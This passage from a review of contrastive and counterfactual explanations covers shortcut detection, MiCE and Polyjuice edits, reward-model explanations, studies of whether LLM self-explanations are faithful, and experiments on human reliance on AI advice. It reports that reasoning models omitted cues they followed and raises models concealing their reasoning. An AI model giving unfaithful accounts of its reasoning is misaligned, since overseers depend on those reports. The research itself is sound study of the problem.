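Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest* uses networks that each detect one kind of difference, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. This approach can prevent a wasted round of training, but it finds only the shortcuts that developers think to look for.

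The final test can be the hardest part of a repair, because it needs images for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose a developer has 200 images for choosing between two repaired models, and the shortcut gives the right answer for 98% of them. The developer can use only the other four to check whether a model has stopped using the shortcut, and one lucky guess changes the accuracy on those four by 25 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that a shortage of such images made choosing between models or adjusting their settings unreliable.

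## Language models: contrastive tests and self-explanations

A developer can change one word of a sentence and leave the rest unchanged, which is much harder with an image, and anyone can see what has changed. But a language model has far more possible outputs than a skin-image classifier, which chooses between two classes. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, and a chatbot writes an answer by doing this again and again. At every step, the model chooses among tens of thousands of words or word fragments, so the question "why this word?" has tens of thousands of possible foils.

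### "Barking" rather than "crying"

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues the words "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary feature attribution usually gives most of the credit to "from", the last word before the prediction. This is true but unhelpful, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing" and so supports "crying" and "walking" just as much. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, instead score each input word for its effect on the choice between two particular outputs. In the simplest version, they erase the word xᵢ and calculate

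S(xᵢ) = [q(t | x) − q(t | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x₋ᵢ)]

Here t is the fact (the word the model predicted), f is the foil, q is the model's score for a word, x is the whole input and x₋ᵢ is the input without xᵢ. In an invented example, erasing "from" lowers the scores of "barking" and "crying" by 5 each, so "from" gets 5 − 5 = 0. Erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 4 and "crying" by only 1, so "dog" gets 4 − 1 = 3. The explanations of the real model also highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying". When the foil was "walking", they highlighted "stop", a word that suggests the dog is doing something unwelcome. Two other versions estimate these effects from gradients, which avoids rerunning the model for every erased word.

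Yin and Neubig checked the scores on sentences where grammar determines the correct word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". The contrastive scores generally identified the deciding word better than ordinary attributions, which sometimes did no better than random numbers.

They also showed ten graduate students unfinished sentences with two possible next words and asked which one GPT-2 had considered more likely. The students were right 61.4% of the time without explanations, 64.0% with ordinary gradient explanations and 65.6% with contrastive ones. With the erasure method, they were right 63.1% of the time with ordinary explanations and 64.6% with contrastive ones. The contrastive versions were significantly better, but only by about 1.5 percentage points. The students called 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations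 useful and 64.9% of the contrastive ones, a much larger improvement. When GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, which is when a developer most needs an explanation, no method got the students above 52.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The smallest edit that flips an answer

An attribution shows which words mattered but not what would have had to be there instead. MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) introduced in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, rewrites a text until a model gives a chosen different answer. It works with a second network, the editor:

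1. Hide the words that most influence the model's output, and train the editor to fill the gaps when it sees the rest of the text and the answer that the text should lead to.
2. Take the text to explain, hide some of its influential words, and give the editor the new answer as its target.
3. Run the model on the editor's versions. Adjust the share of hidden words, up to 55%, to find a small edit that works.
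4. If no version produces the new answer, keep the three most promising and edit them again, for at most three rounds.

In one reading test, a letter mentions meeting Ann at the train station, and the model answers that she will travel "by train". To change the answer to "on foot", MiCE changed the meeting place to her home and added the words "on foot". A target answer of "by car" would have required a different edit.

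MiCE changed the model's answer for all 5,000 film reviews, 99% of newsgroup messages and at least 91% of reading questions. Its edits changed between 17% and 34% of the words on average, so "minimal" overstates how small they were, and smaller edits could exist. Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with those of people who had rewritten 76 film reviews. The people were trying to reverse each review's meaning rather than change a model's answer. They changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed 18%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people changed.

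That difference is useful for debugging. MiCE changed the model's prediction for one review from positive to negative by replacing "7/10" with "4/10", although the text still praised the film. Ross and colleagues examined the 902 reviews for which MiCE had flipped the prediction by changing at most 5% of the words. Ratings such as "4/10" and "10/10" were among the items it replaced most often, relative to how common they are. A score in a review could apparently override the rest of the text in the model's prediction. This shortcut is harder to catch than the snow behind the wolves, because a rating is good evidence of the reviewer's opinion and fails only when the score and the text disagree.

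### Contrast sets and extra training data

MiCE needs access to the model's gradients and took about 15 seconds per film review. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general-purpose generator that does not use the model under test. It is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of similar sentences to alter a sentence in a requested way, such as negating it, deleting a phrase or swapping two nouns. From "It is great for kids", it produces "It is not great for kids" and "It is great for no one". Wu and colleagues point out that people who write such variations by hand tend to think of the first and miss the second.

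A developer can use these sentences as a contrast set, which *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines as a sample of labelled inputs close to an original. A model is consistent on the set if it labels every member correctly. For Polyjuice, paid workers labelled the altered sentences, and Wu and colleagues kept those whose correct label differed from the original's. The table gives results for the best publicly available model on each task.

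| Task | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered versions | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the review positive? | 93.8% | 84.9% | 76.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.6% | 72.3% | 56.4% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 87.5% | 75.3% | 61.1% |

On the second task, a developer who looked only at the originals would have thought the model was wrong in one case out of 12, but it got at least one sentence wrong in over 40% of the pairs. Accuracy on contrast sets written by experts had fallen by an average of 9.8 percentage points, so the cheaper sets were about as difficult.

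Developers can also add altered sentences to the training data, which researchers call counterfactually augmented data. If "great for kids" and "great for no one" appear with opposite labels, a model cannot get both right by relying on "great". Writing each example by hand takes four to five minutes. *AutoCAD* (2022) also warns that annotators who keep making the same kinds of edits can strengthen existing shortcuts or introduce new ones.

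Wu and colleagues trained one sentiment model on 4,000 original sentences plus 2,000 counterfactuals from Polyjuice, and another on 6,000 originals. Their accuracy on ordinary reviews was nearly the same, at 92.7% and 92.9%. The Polyjuice model was more accurate on one set of Twitter messages (90.7% against 88.9%) and on film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse their meaning (89.7% against 86.5%). These gains were modest. On the other two tasks, randomly chosen counterfactuals seemed no more useful than the same amount of ordinary data, so the researchers had to target the edits at words such as prepositions. Training on as many counterfactuals as originals could harm performance.

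A developer turns Polyjuice's sentences into explanations by selecting those that change the model's output most. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that people could not predict the model's answers to these sentences. This makes the sentences useful for exposing surprising behavior, but it also means that the original answer had taught people little about how the model would respond to similar sentences.

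### What a reward model rewards

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers as people would. A mistaken preference in the reward model can spread to the chatbot. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. They have GPT-4o rewrite the preferred answer to be worse in one of 15 respects, such as clarity, correctness or harmlessness, and the rejected answer to be better. A rewritten answer that reverses the preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual, which shows that the preference would hold even with that change.

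The method produced rewrites of both answers that reversed the preference in 69% of comparisons from a dataset about harmlessness, 80% from one about helpfulness, and 33% from one with much longer answers. Two rival methods never exceeded 26%.

One reward model correctly preferred a refusal to discuss betting on dog fights. However, it scored the refusal higher when GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added false information. It also scored the rejected answer higher when GPT-4o added details on how to identify winning dogs, and one such version scored higher than the refusal. The models in the main experiments had at most 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), which was small even in 2024, but two models with 8 billion also preferred some disrespectful versions.

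Two models can also prefer the same answer for different reasons. In one comparison, both preferred an answer that declined to give out information about a phone number. One model reversed its preference when the refusal was rewritten to be less assertive or less polite. The other did so only when the rewrite made the answer less sensitive or less informative, and Jiang and colleagues judge that this second model's preference had a more trustworthy basis. A test that only counted correct preferences would have scored the two models equally. However, a rewrite may change more than the intended quality. A less assertive answer may also be longer, for example, so a developer should confirm a suspected fault with simpler edits.

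### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Unlike the bank's formula or an X-ray classifier, a chatbot can also answer questions about its decisions. Researchers can test one kind of answer directly by asking a model to classify a text, asking it for the smallest edit that would change the classification, and running it on the edited text in a new conversation. The conversation must be new because the model's earlier answer could otherwise influence the result.

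In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024 to edit texts so that the models' own answers would change. On film reviews, the edits changed the answer 4% of the time for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) and 89% for the largest (70 billion). For the smallest and largest Qwen models, the figures were 12% and 87%. The largest models changed between 8% and 22% of a review, depending on the wording of the request.

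A large model could achieve these flip rates without knowing what its own answer depended on, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change the answer of almost any competent classifier. In the basic version of the test, the prompt referred to "the classifier" without telling the model that it was the classifier. In another version, the model first had to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. Its edits were usually smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, which makes such explanations look better to a reader. The explanations were no more faithful, however, because the edits did not flip the answer more consistently.

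A harder test checks whether a smaller edit would also have changed the model's answer. This is impossible with free text because nobody can try every sentence. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using three small sets of invented cases, about house prices, people's incomes and heart disease. The housing set contained 1,600 houses, covering every combination of the permitted values for size, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers asked seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, whether each house cost more than $1.5 million. Because they had each model's answer to every case, they knew its whole decision boundary and could look up the smallest change that would flip any answer.

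When the models were simply asked for a counterfactual, nearly all their edits worked, but they were far too large. For houses that o3 had put below $1.5 million, its counterfactual was the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When the models were asked for the smallest change, their edits were much smaller but usually failed. Averaged over the seven models, the share of edits that worked on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows o3's results. The overshoot is how much larger the working edits were than the smallest possible change, as a percentage of the greatest distance between any two cases.

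| o3's edits | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overshoot, any change requested | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| Overshoot, smallest change requested | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Exactly the smallest change, any requested | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly the smallest change, smallest requested | 26% | 24% | 18% |

The low overshoot in the second row counts only the edits that worked, and only about 40% of o3's edits did when it had to find the smallest change. Ana's bank could also overshoot or fall short in its explanation. It could tell her that it would have approved her on €200,000, which is true but nearly useless, or on €40,000, which is false because she would score only 7.

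The most likely cause of the failures that Mayne and colleagues found is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 chains of reasoning, a DeepSeek model discussed how an outside classifier would respond but never how it would respond itself. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. They ruled out random variation in the answers, since 91% of one Llama model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic was not the main problem either. In a separate quiz, o3 always picked the closest of four houses, but its counterfactuals were hardly better than those of models that did badly on the quiz.

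This may not conflict with the high flip rates that Kalyvas and colleagues found, because the tasks differ. Changing "dull" to "engaging" moves a review well past the decision boundary, and common knowledge is enough to choose the words. Choosing a house size that is just large enough to change the prediction requires knowing where this particular model's decision boundary is.

### Can an explanation predict the next answer?

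Most explanations that chatbots give are ordinary sentences, such as "the patient's age and chest pain suggest heart disease", rather than counterfactuals. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed judging these explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well they let someone predict the model's answers to altered questions. An explanation should contain enough information to support such predictions, and the predictions should be right.

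A correct prediction may owe nothing to the explanation, though, because the altered question may have an obvious answer. Newer tests therefore have the predictor guess with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the difference as

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is its accuracy with it. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It is 0 if the explanation doesn't help and negative if it misleads.

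The study tested 18 models, all from 2025, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. For most topics, the two questions in a pair described real cases that differed in at most two features. Five other AI models made the predictions. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five were wrong even with the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All five wrong |
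| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |

Every model's explanations helped on average, a more encouraging result than those of the counterfactual tests. The smallest models did worst, but there was no clear trend among the commercial ones, so models released in 2026 may not explain themselves any better.

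The size of the gain depends partly on the predictor. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones. Without explanations, the predictors often expected the model's answer to change when it stayed the same, and the explanations corrected much of this. All the predictors were AI models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test on people as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

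Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain any self-knowledge by swapping each one for an explanation by a model from a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The average gain for the GPT-5 models was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the other models' explanations. The other families showed smaller differences, down to 1.7 percentage points. A model therefore seems to have some information about itself that other models lack, but about nine tenths of the benefit came from reasons that any capable model could have guessed from the question and the answer.

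Researchers disagree about whether self-explanations can be faithful at all. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate record of how it reached the answer. The consistent advantage over outsiders counts against the strongest version of this argument, but the advantage is small enough to be consistent with a weaker version.

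The average also hides some bad failures. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It continued, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. The principle was respectable enough that a reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt it. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Across all the models, the gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where some small models' explanations made predictions worse.

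### Reasons that leave out the real influence

The dilemma illustrates another kind of test, in which researchers change one part of the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention that part. If changing only a patient's age reverses a diagnosis, a faithful explanation should mention age. Matton and colleagues used this test in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), changing one concept at a time. As Mayne and colleagues summarise it, models were less faithful on ethical questions, and larger models were not more faithful than smaller ones. They add that the method can produce unrealistic cases. When they applied it to descriptions of breast cancer patients, some results made no medical sense.

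A related test adds a cue that should not affect the answer, such as a hint about which option is correct, and checks whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, used such cues on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that they did not always mention the cues they followed. If a cue changed the answer and the reasoning omits it, the reasoning is incomplete. The test cannot show that the reasoning is complete, because a model that mentions the cue may still leave out something else.

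Mayne and colleagues point out that these tests also have fewer cases to examine, because newer models follow planted cues less often. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Simulatability avoids this problem, since a model's answers will always change when relevant facts do. However, nobody has shown that a model that explains itself fairly well in harmless tests would also do so if it had an incentive to conceal its reasoning.

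### Checking a model's account before using it

Self-explanations are an easy way to get ideas for debugging. If a model attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, the developer can change the age and run the model again in a new conversation. If the answer stays the same, the developer should repeat the test on other patients before dropping the idea, because age may matter only near the decision boundary. Asking a chatbot for an edit is much quicker than running MiCE, but the chatbot doesn't check its edit against the model before reporting it, as MiCE does.

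Errors matter more when an organisation gives someone the model's account as the reason for a decision. Suppose Ana's bank replaced its formula with a language model, and the model wrote that it would have approved her if she had earned €40,000. The bank could test this by setting her income to €40,000 and running the model again, preferably several times because its answers may vary. The bank should use a search program, rather than ask the model, to find the smallest change that would get her approved. With only three features, it could try every realistic combination, as the 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues did with the houses.

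The rest of the letter is harder to check. "We gave most weight to your payment record" sounds like a report of what happened, but the model may have produced a likely reason for a refusal, as a model that played no part in the decision could. If that reason is wrong, the bank has not met the European legal requirement to describe the procedure it actually applied. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking a model to explain itself can affect the decision. This matters when a bank asks for reasons only after a complaint, because its prompt then differs from the one that produced the refusal.

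A protected characteristic may have affected a decision even if it is missing from the stated reasons, as with the law students' counterfactuals. In the income task, Mayne and colleagues found no sign that explanations were especially misleading when race, sex or age changed, but the answers to the dilemma depended on sex even though it was not part of the stated principle. An investigator would learn more by changing the applicant's sex and rerunning the model. This test could still miss a model that infers sex from something else in the file, such as a first name, so the investigator would have to change that too.

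## People deciding with AI advice: do contrastive explanations help?

A bank can rerun its model to check an explanation before sending it, but a doctor with a patient waiting usually has to judge the system's advice from what is on the screen. An explanation should help her tell good advice from bad.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose an AI system chooses between two diagnoses and is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who always follows it is also right in 80 cases. A second doctor accepts 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she is right in 72 + 12 = 84 cases. Her overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations she accepts, is 8/20 = 40%. She also underrelies on the system, because she rejects 8 correct recommendations.

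If explanations now persuade her to accept four more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones, she is still right in 76 + 8 = 84 cases, although she may well report that she trusts the system more. Greater trust is therefore a poor measure of success, and researchers need to observe decisions as well as ask for opinions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, cite an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

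### Can a person and an AI system beat either alone?

Many studies have found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the systems in these studies were much more accurate than the people, so people would have done better still by always following the advice. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with explained advice 75%, and the system alone 87%. The explanations may have helped only by making people more likely to follow the advice.

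Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. In the study, 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Every group with AI help saw the system's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these highlighted either the words favouring the recommended answer or the words favouring each answer, in different colours. For the LSAT, they were short written arguments.

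On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, while people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, and on beer reviews it was 88% when highlights supported the recommended answer.

The averages for the beer reviews and the LSAT combine two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the example of the second doctor. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and 30% of participants reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT.

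Highlighting the evidence for both answers comes closest to a contrastive explanation. It made people less likely to agree with the AI when the AI's confidence was low, which is when it was most often wrong. Their overall accuracy did not improve, because doubting a recommendation helps only when the recommendation is wrong. Another version used highlights chosen by a person instead of an algorithm, and showed the evidence for both answers only when the AI was unsure. On beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw this version called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but they were no more accurate.

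### A foil predicted from other people's choices

The foil is obvious when there are only two possible answers, but with seven, a system has to find out or guess which one the person had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts the answer most people would give and uses it as the foil.

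Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The system recommends pilates, with the explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better but does less for flexibility. The explanation leaves out everything the two exercises have in common.

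Behind the recommendation is a formula that adds up how well an exercise suits a person's fitness, goals and preferences:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Each g measures the match on one feature, such as flexibility, and each w is the weight on that feature. The system uses two sets of weights and produces an explanation in four steps:

1. Score the exercises with weights learned from the rankings of an exercise scientist. The highest score gives the recommendation, which is the fact.
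2. Score them again with weights learned from 100 choices by 20 laypeople. The highest score, leaving out the recommended exercise, gives the foil.
3. For each feature, calculate wⱼ × (gⱼ for the fact − gⱼ for the foil), using the expert's weights. Positive results favour the recommendation, negative ones favour the foil, and features with a result of zero drop out.
4. Have a language model, GPT-4, turn the remaining features into prose and add basic facts, such as that pilates lengthens the muscles.

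Suppose, using invented numbers, that pilates gives Natalie 3 points for flexibility, 1 for muscle and 1 for being indoors, while resistance training gives her 0, 2 and 1. The differences are +3, −1 and 0, so the explanation includes flexibility and muscle but not the indoor setting.

The researchers randomly assigned 628 participants to five groups. The first group had no AI help. The second received a "unilateral" explanation, which gives all the reasons for the recommendation without comparing it with anything. The third saw the recommendation contrasted with the predicted choice, and the fourth saw it contrasted with a randomly picked exercise. The fifth group chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. Everyone answered five questions without help, then 14 in their assigned condition, then five more without help.

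The researchers wanted to control the AI's mistakes, so they simulated its recommendations and made 4 of the 14 wrong. The table shows the results, adjusted for participants' scores on the first five questions.

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct with this help | Wrong advice followed | Correct afterwards, without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
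| Contrast with predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with random choice | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with own choice, made first | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People learned more from contrastive explanations with a predicted foil than from unilateral ones, a statistically significant difference of 8 percentage points, or 0.4 questions on a five-question test. None of the contrastive designs significantly changed accuracy during the 14 questions or reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants who had its help were right only 14% of the time, about half as often as people without it.

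Every group that had help fell short of the standard Bansal and colleagues proposed. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 questions (71%), so a participant who copied every recommendation would have beaten each group's average. Participants followed too much wrong advice and rejected a good deal of correct advice.

The gain in skill is still valuable, because AI help can leave people less able to work without it. Someone who understands the task better may also catch more of the system's mistakes later. The experiment did not test this, because the last five questions involved no AI. Those questions also came immediately after the others, so nobody knows whether the learning lasted. The participants were crowd workers, and they did a single task with many facts to learn. Buçinca and colleagues expect smaller gains in work such as hiring, where there are fewer facts to learn.

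The benefit also varied between participants. With predicted foils, those who had scored high on a test of open-minded thinking got 52% of the final questions right, compared with 42% for those who had scored low.

Participants' impressions did not reliably reflect these effects. How competent they felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Those who reported more trust in the AI and a stronger connection with it made more correct decisions, but they also followed more of its wrong advice. As in the example of the doctor, trust was associated with agreeing with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

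### Rules and examples

An explanation can present a contrast as a rule or as a pair of cases. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2020) compared the two using healthy volunteers, who imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and were advised by a simulated system to take more or less insulin than usual. The rule was a counterfactual explanation because it stated the value at which the advice would have changed, such as a temperature above 30 °C. The pair of cases described similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which different advice had been correct.

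The first experiment tested whether 45 people understood the system. After 18 practice cases, those shown rules were much better at naming the factor that had determined the system's advice than those shown examples or no explanation. They also reported understanding the system better than people without explanations did. But they were not significantly better at predicting its advice in 30 new cases, a skill users would need to know when to expect a mistake. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

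In the second experiment, 45 other people made the dosing decisions themselves. They learned from feedback during practice that the system was wrong in a third of cases. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade them to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions compared with no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected examples, but not dry, factual rules, to persuade people.

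The design of the system's mistakes helps explain this failure. In the experiment, a temperature above 26 °C called for a higher dose, but the system only took heat into account above 31 °C. A rule that gave 31 °C as the threshold described the system accurately, but at 28 °C only someone who already knew the correct threshold could tell that the advice was wrong. The researchers similarly attribute their results to both styles giving details about one decision without the reasoning or causes behind it.

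### Shorter explanations for software agents

Contrastive explanations are at least quicker to read. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) measured how much shorter they are for software agents that choose actions from their beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get free coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that the agent wants kitchen coffee, that a colleague with a coffee machine is out, and that it prefers the kitchen to a shop. If someone asks why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, only two parts remain, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one.

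The method arranges the agent's goals and options as a tree and finds the point where the fact and the foil branch apart. It then discards the reasons for choices above that point, since these apply to both. Winikoff tested it on 1,000 randomly generated trees. When the full explanation had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation was about the same length no matter how long the full one was.

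Winikoff then surveyed people about a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that searches for missing people, and analysed 104 responses. Each participant saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. The table gives the median trust in each system on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Search drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

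Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but not significantly higher than with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. This suggests that contrastive explanations helped mainly by avoiding the harm done by long ones. When participants compared the two directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest.

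The survey measured what people reported and gave them no advice to accept or reject. Winikoff regards both systems as trustworthy, so higher trust was reasonable, but the same explanations might also raise trust in a system that deserved less. Reports of trust can also be unstable. Winikoff excluded another 27 people who passed the attention checks because their answers to a short and a long set of questions about trust differed too much.

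### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people overrely on AI partly because checking its advice takes too much work. In their account, people weigh that effort against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as long as doing the task alone, many people will do neither and accept the recommendation. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes the AI's mistakes easy to see.

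One study used mazes with four possible exits to test whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people. Some participants saw only the recommendation, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are tiring to solve by eye, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

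Other experiments changed how much effort checking took and how well it was rewarded. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but were harder to follow, and people who received them overrelied as much as those without an explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody in a group of 15 followed the wrong advice. Overreliance also fell when the payment for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, so it was not simply due to an inability to resist the AI.

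This account fits some of the other results. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's information. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 17% of people judging reviews said they used them to check the AI, compared with 2% of people answering LSAT questions, where checking means working through an argument.

But mazes suit explanations unusually well, because a path to the exit proves that the answer is correct. Highlighted words don't prove that a review is positive, nor do a patient's age and symptoms prove a diagnosis. A system that could colour the illegal part of its path blue could also detect that its answer was wrong and look for another.

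A contrastive explanation is easy to read, but that does not make the advice easy to check. In the exercise study, the facts were correct even when they supported a wrong recommendation, so checking them would not have revealed the mistake. For example, Pilates is better for flexibility than resistance training even when a third exercise would suit the person best. To reduce overreliance, a contrast would have to include something that looks wrong when the advice is wrong.

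### When the system guesses the wrong foil

A contrastive explanation that uses the wrong foil can leave out the reason the person needs. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. The pancake has to be ready in either case, so the method removed that fact. The explanation therefore didn't tell people why the robot had turned the pancake at that moment, if that was what they were wondering. Participants preferred the full explanation in this scenario, and Winikoff thinks the unexpected foil may be why.

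If a participant thinks Natalie should swim, a comparison of pilates with resistance training does not explain why swimming is a worse choice. The participant may give up her answer anyway because the AI recommended something else, or keep it because nothing she read counts against it.

A poor foil can also make bad advice look good. When the simulated AI in the exercise study was wrong, it recommended the mistake laypeople were most likely to make and contrasted it with their second most likely mistake. A participant who had the correct exercise in mind therefore read a sound argument that one wrong answer was better than another. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this as one reason overreliance did not fall. They also mention a fact-checking experiment in which people followed fewer of a language model's wrong verdicts when explanations gave evidence both for and against each claim. Those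 explanations could not compare two wrong answers, because each claim was either true or false.

Predicting the foil more accurately might help, but the evidence is weak. People learned somewhat more with predicted foils than with random ones (47% against 41% on the final questions), but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The comparison may understate the harm of a bad guess, because nearly any of the seven exercises would do Natalie some good. In medicine, an explanation of why an antibiotic was better than an unrelated heart drug would only waste the doctor's time.

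The model of laypeople's choices was also imprecise. Given two exercises, it identified the one a new person would prefer 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Laypeople often disagreed with one another, so a single model could not have matched all of them. A model of each user might do better, but it would need a record of that person's earlier decisions, which doesn't exist for new users.

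Asking people for their own answer first removes the need to guess it. In the exercise study, however, people learned no more this way than with the predicted foil, and they felt less competent and less free in their choices. Earlier research had found that people who commit to an answer before seeing advice follow wrong advice less often. That did not happen here, perhaps because the explanation was a direct argument against the answer they had just given.

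Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil in their question, as in "Why pilates rather than swimming?" Unlike in the design that people disliked, users would not have to commit to an answer before every recommendation, and only those who disagreed or were curious would need to ask. The method can already answer such questions, but the survey used foils chosen in advance, so it did not test whether people would ask them or whether asking would improve their decisions.

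## People given counterfactuals: what they learn and whether they accept the decision

Ana reads an explanation after the bank has refused her, so she has no advice to accept or reject. She may learn something from it about how the bank's model works, and it may affect whether she accepts the refusal or challenges it. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately, and neither very often. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review which found that only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

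### Predicting an app's verdict on drivers

Warren and colleagues used an invented phone app, SafeLimit, to test what people learn from counterfactuals. The app judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving by applying a standard formula to five features: the amount drunk, the time spent drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty. In the first part, 127 participants predicted the app's verdicts on 40 people and saw the correct answer after each prediction. In the second part, they predicted 40 more verdicts without feedback.

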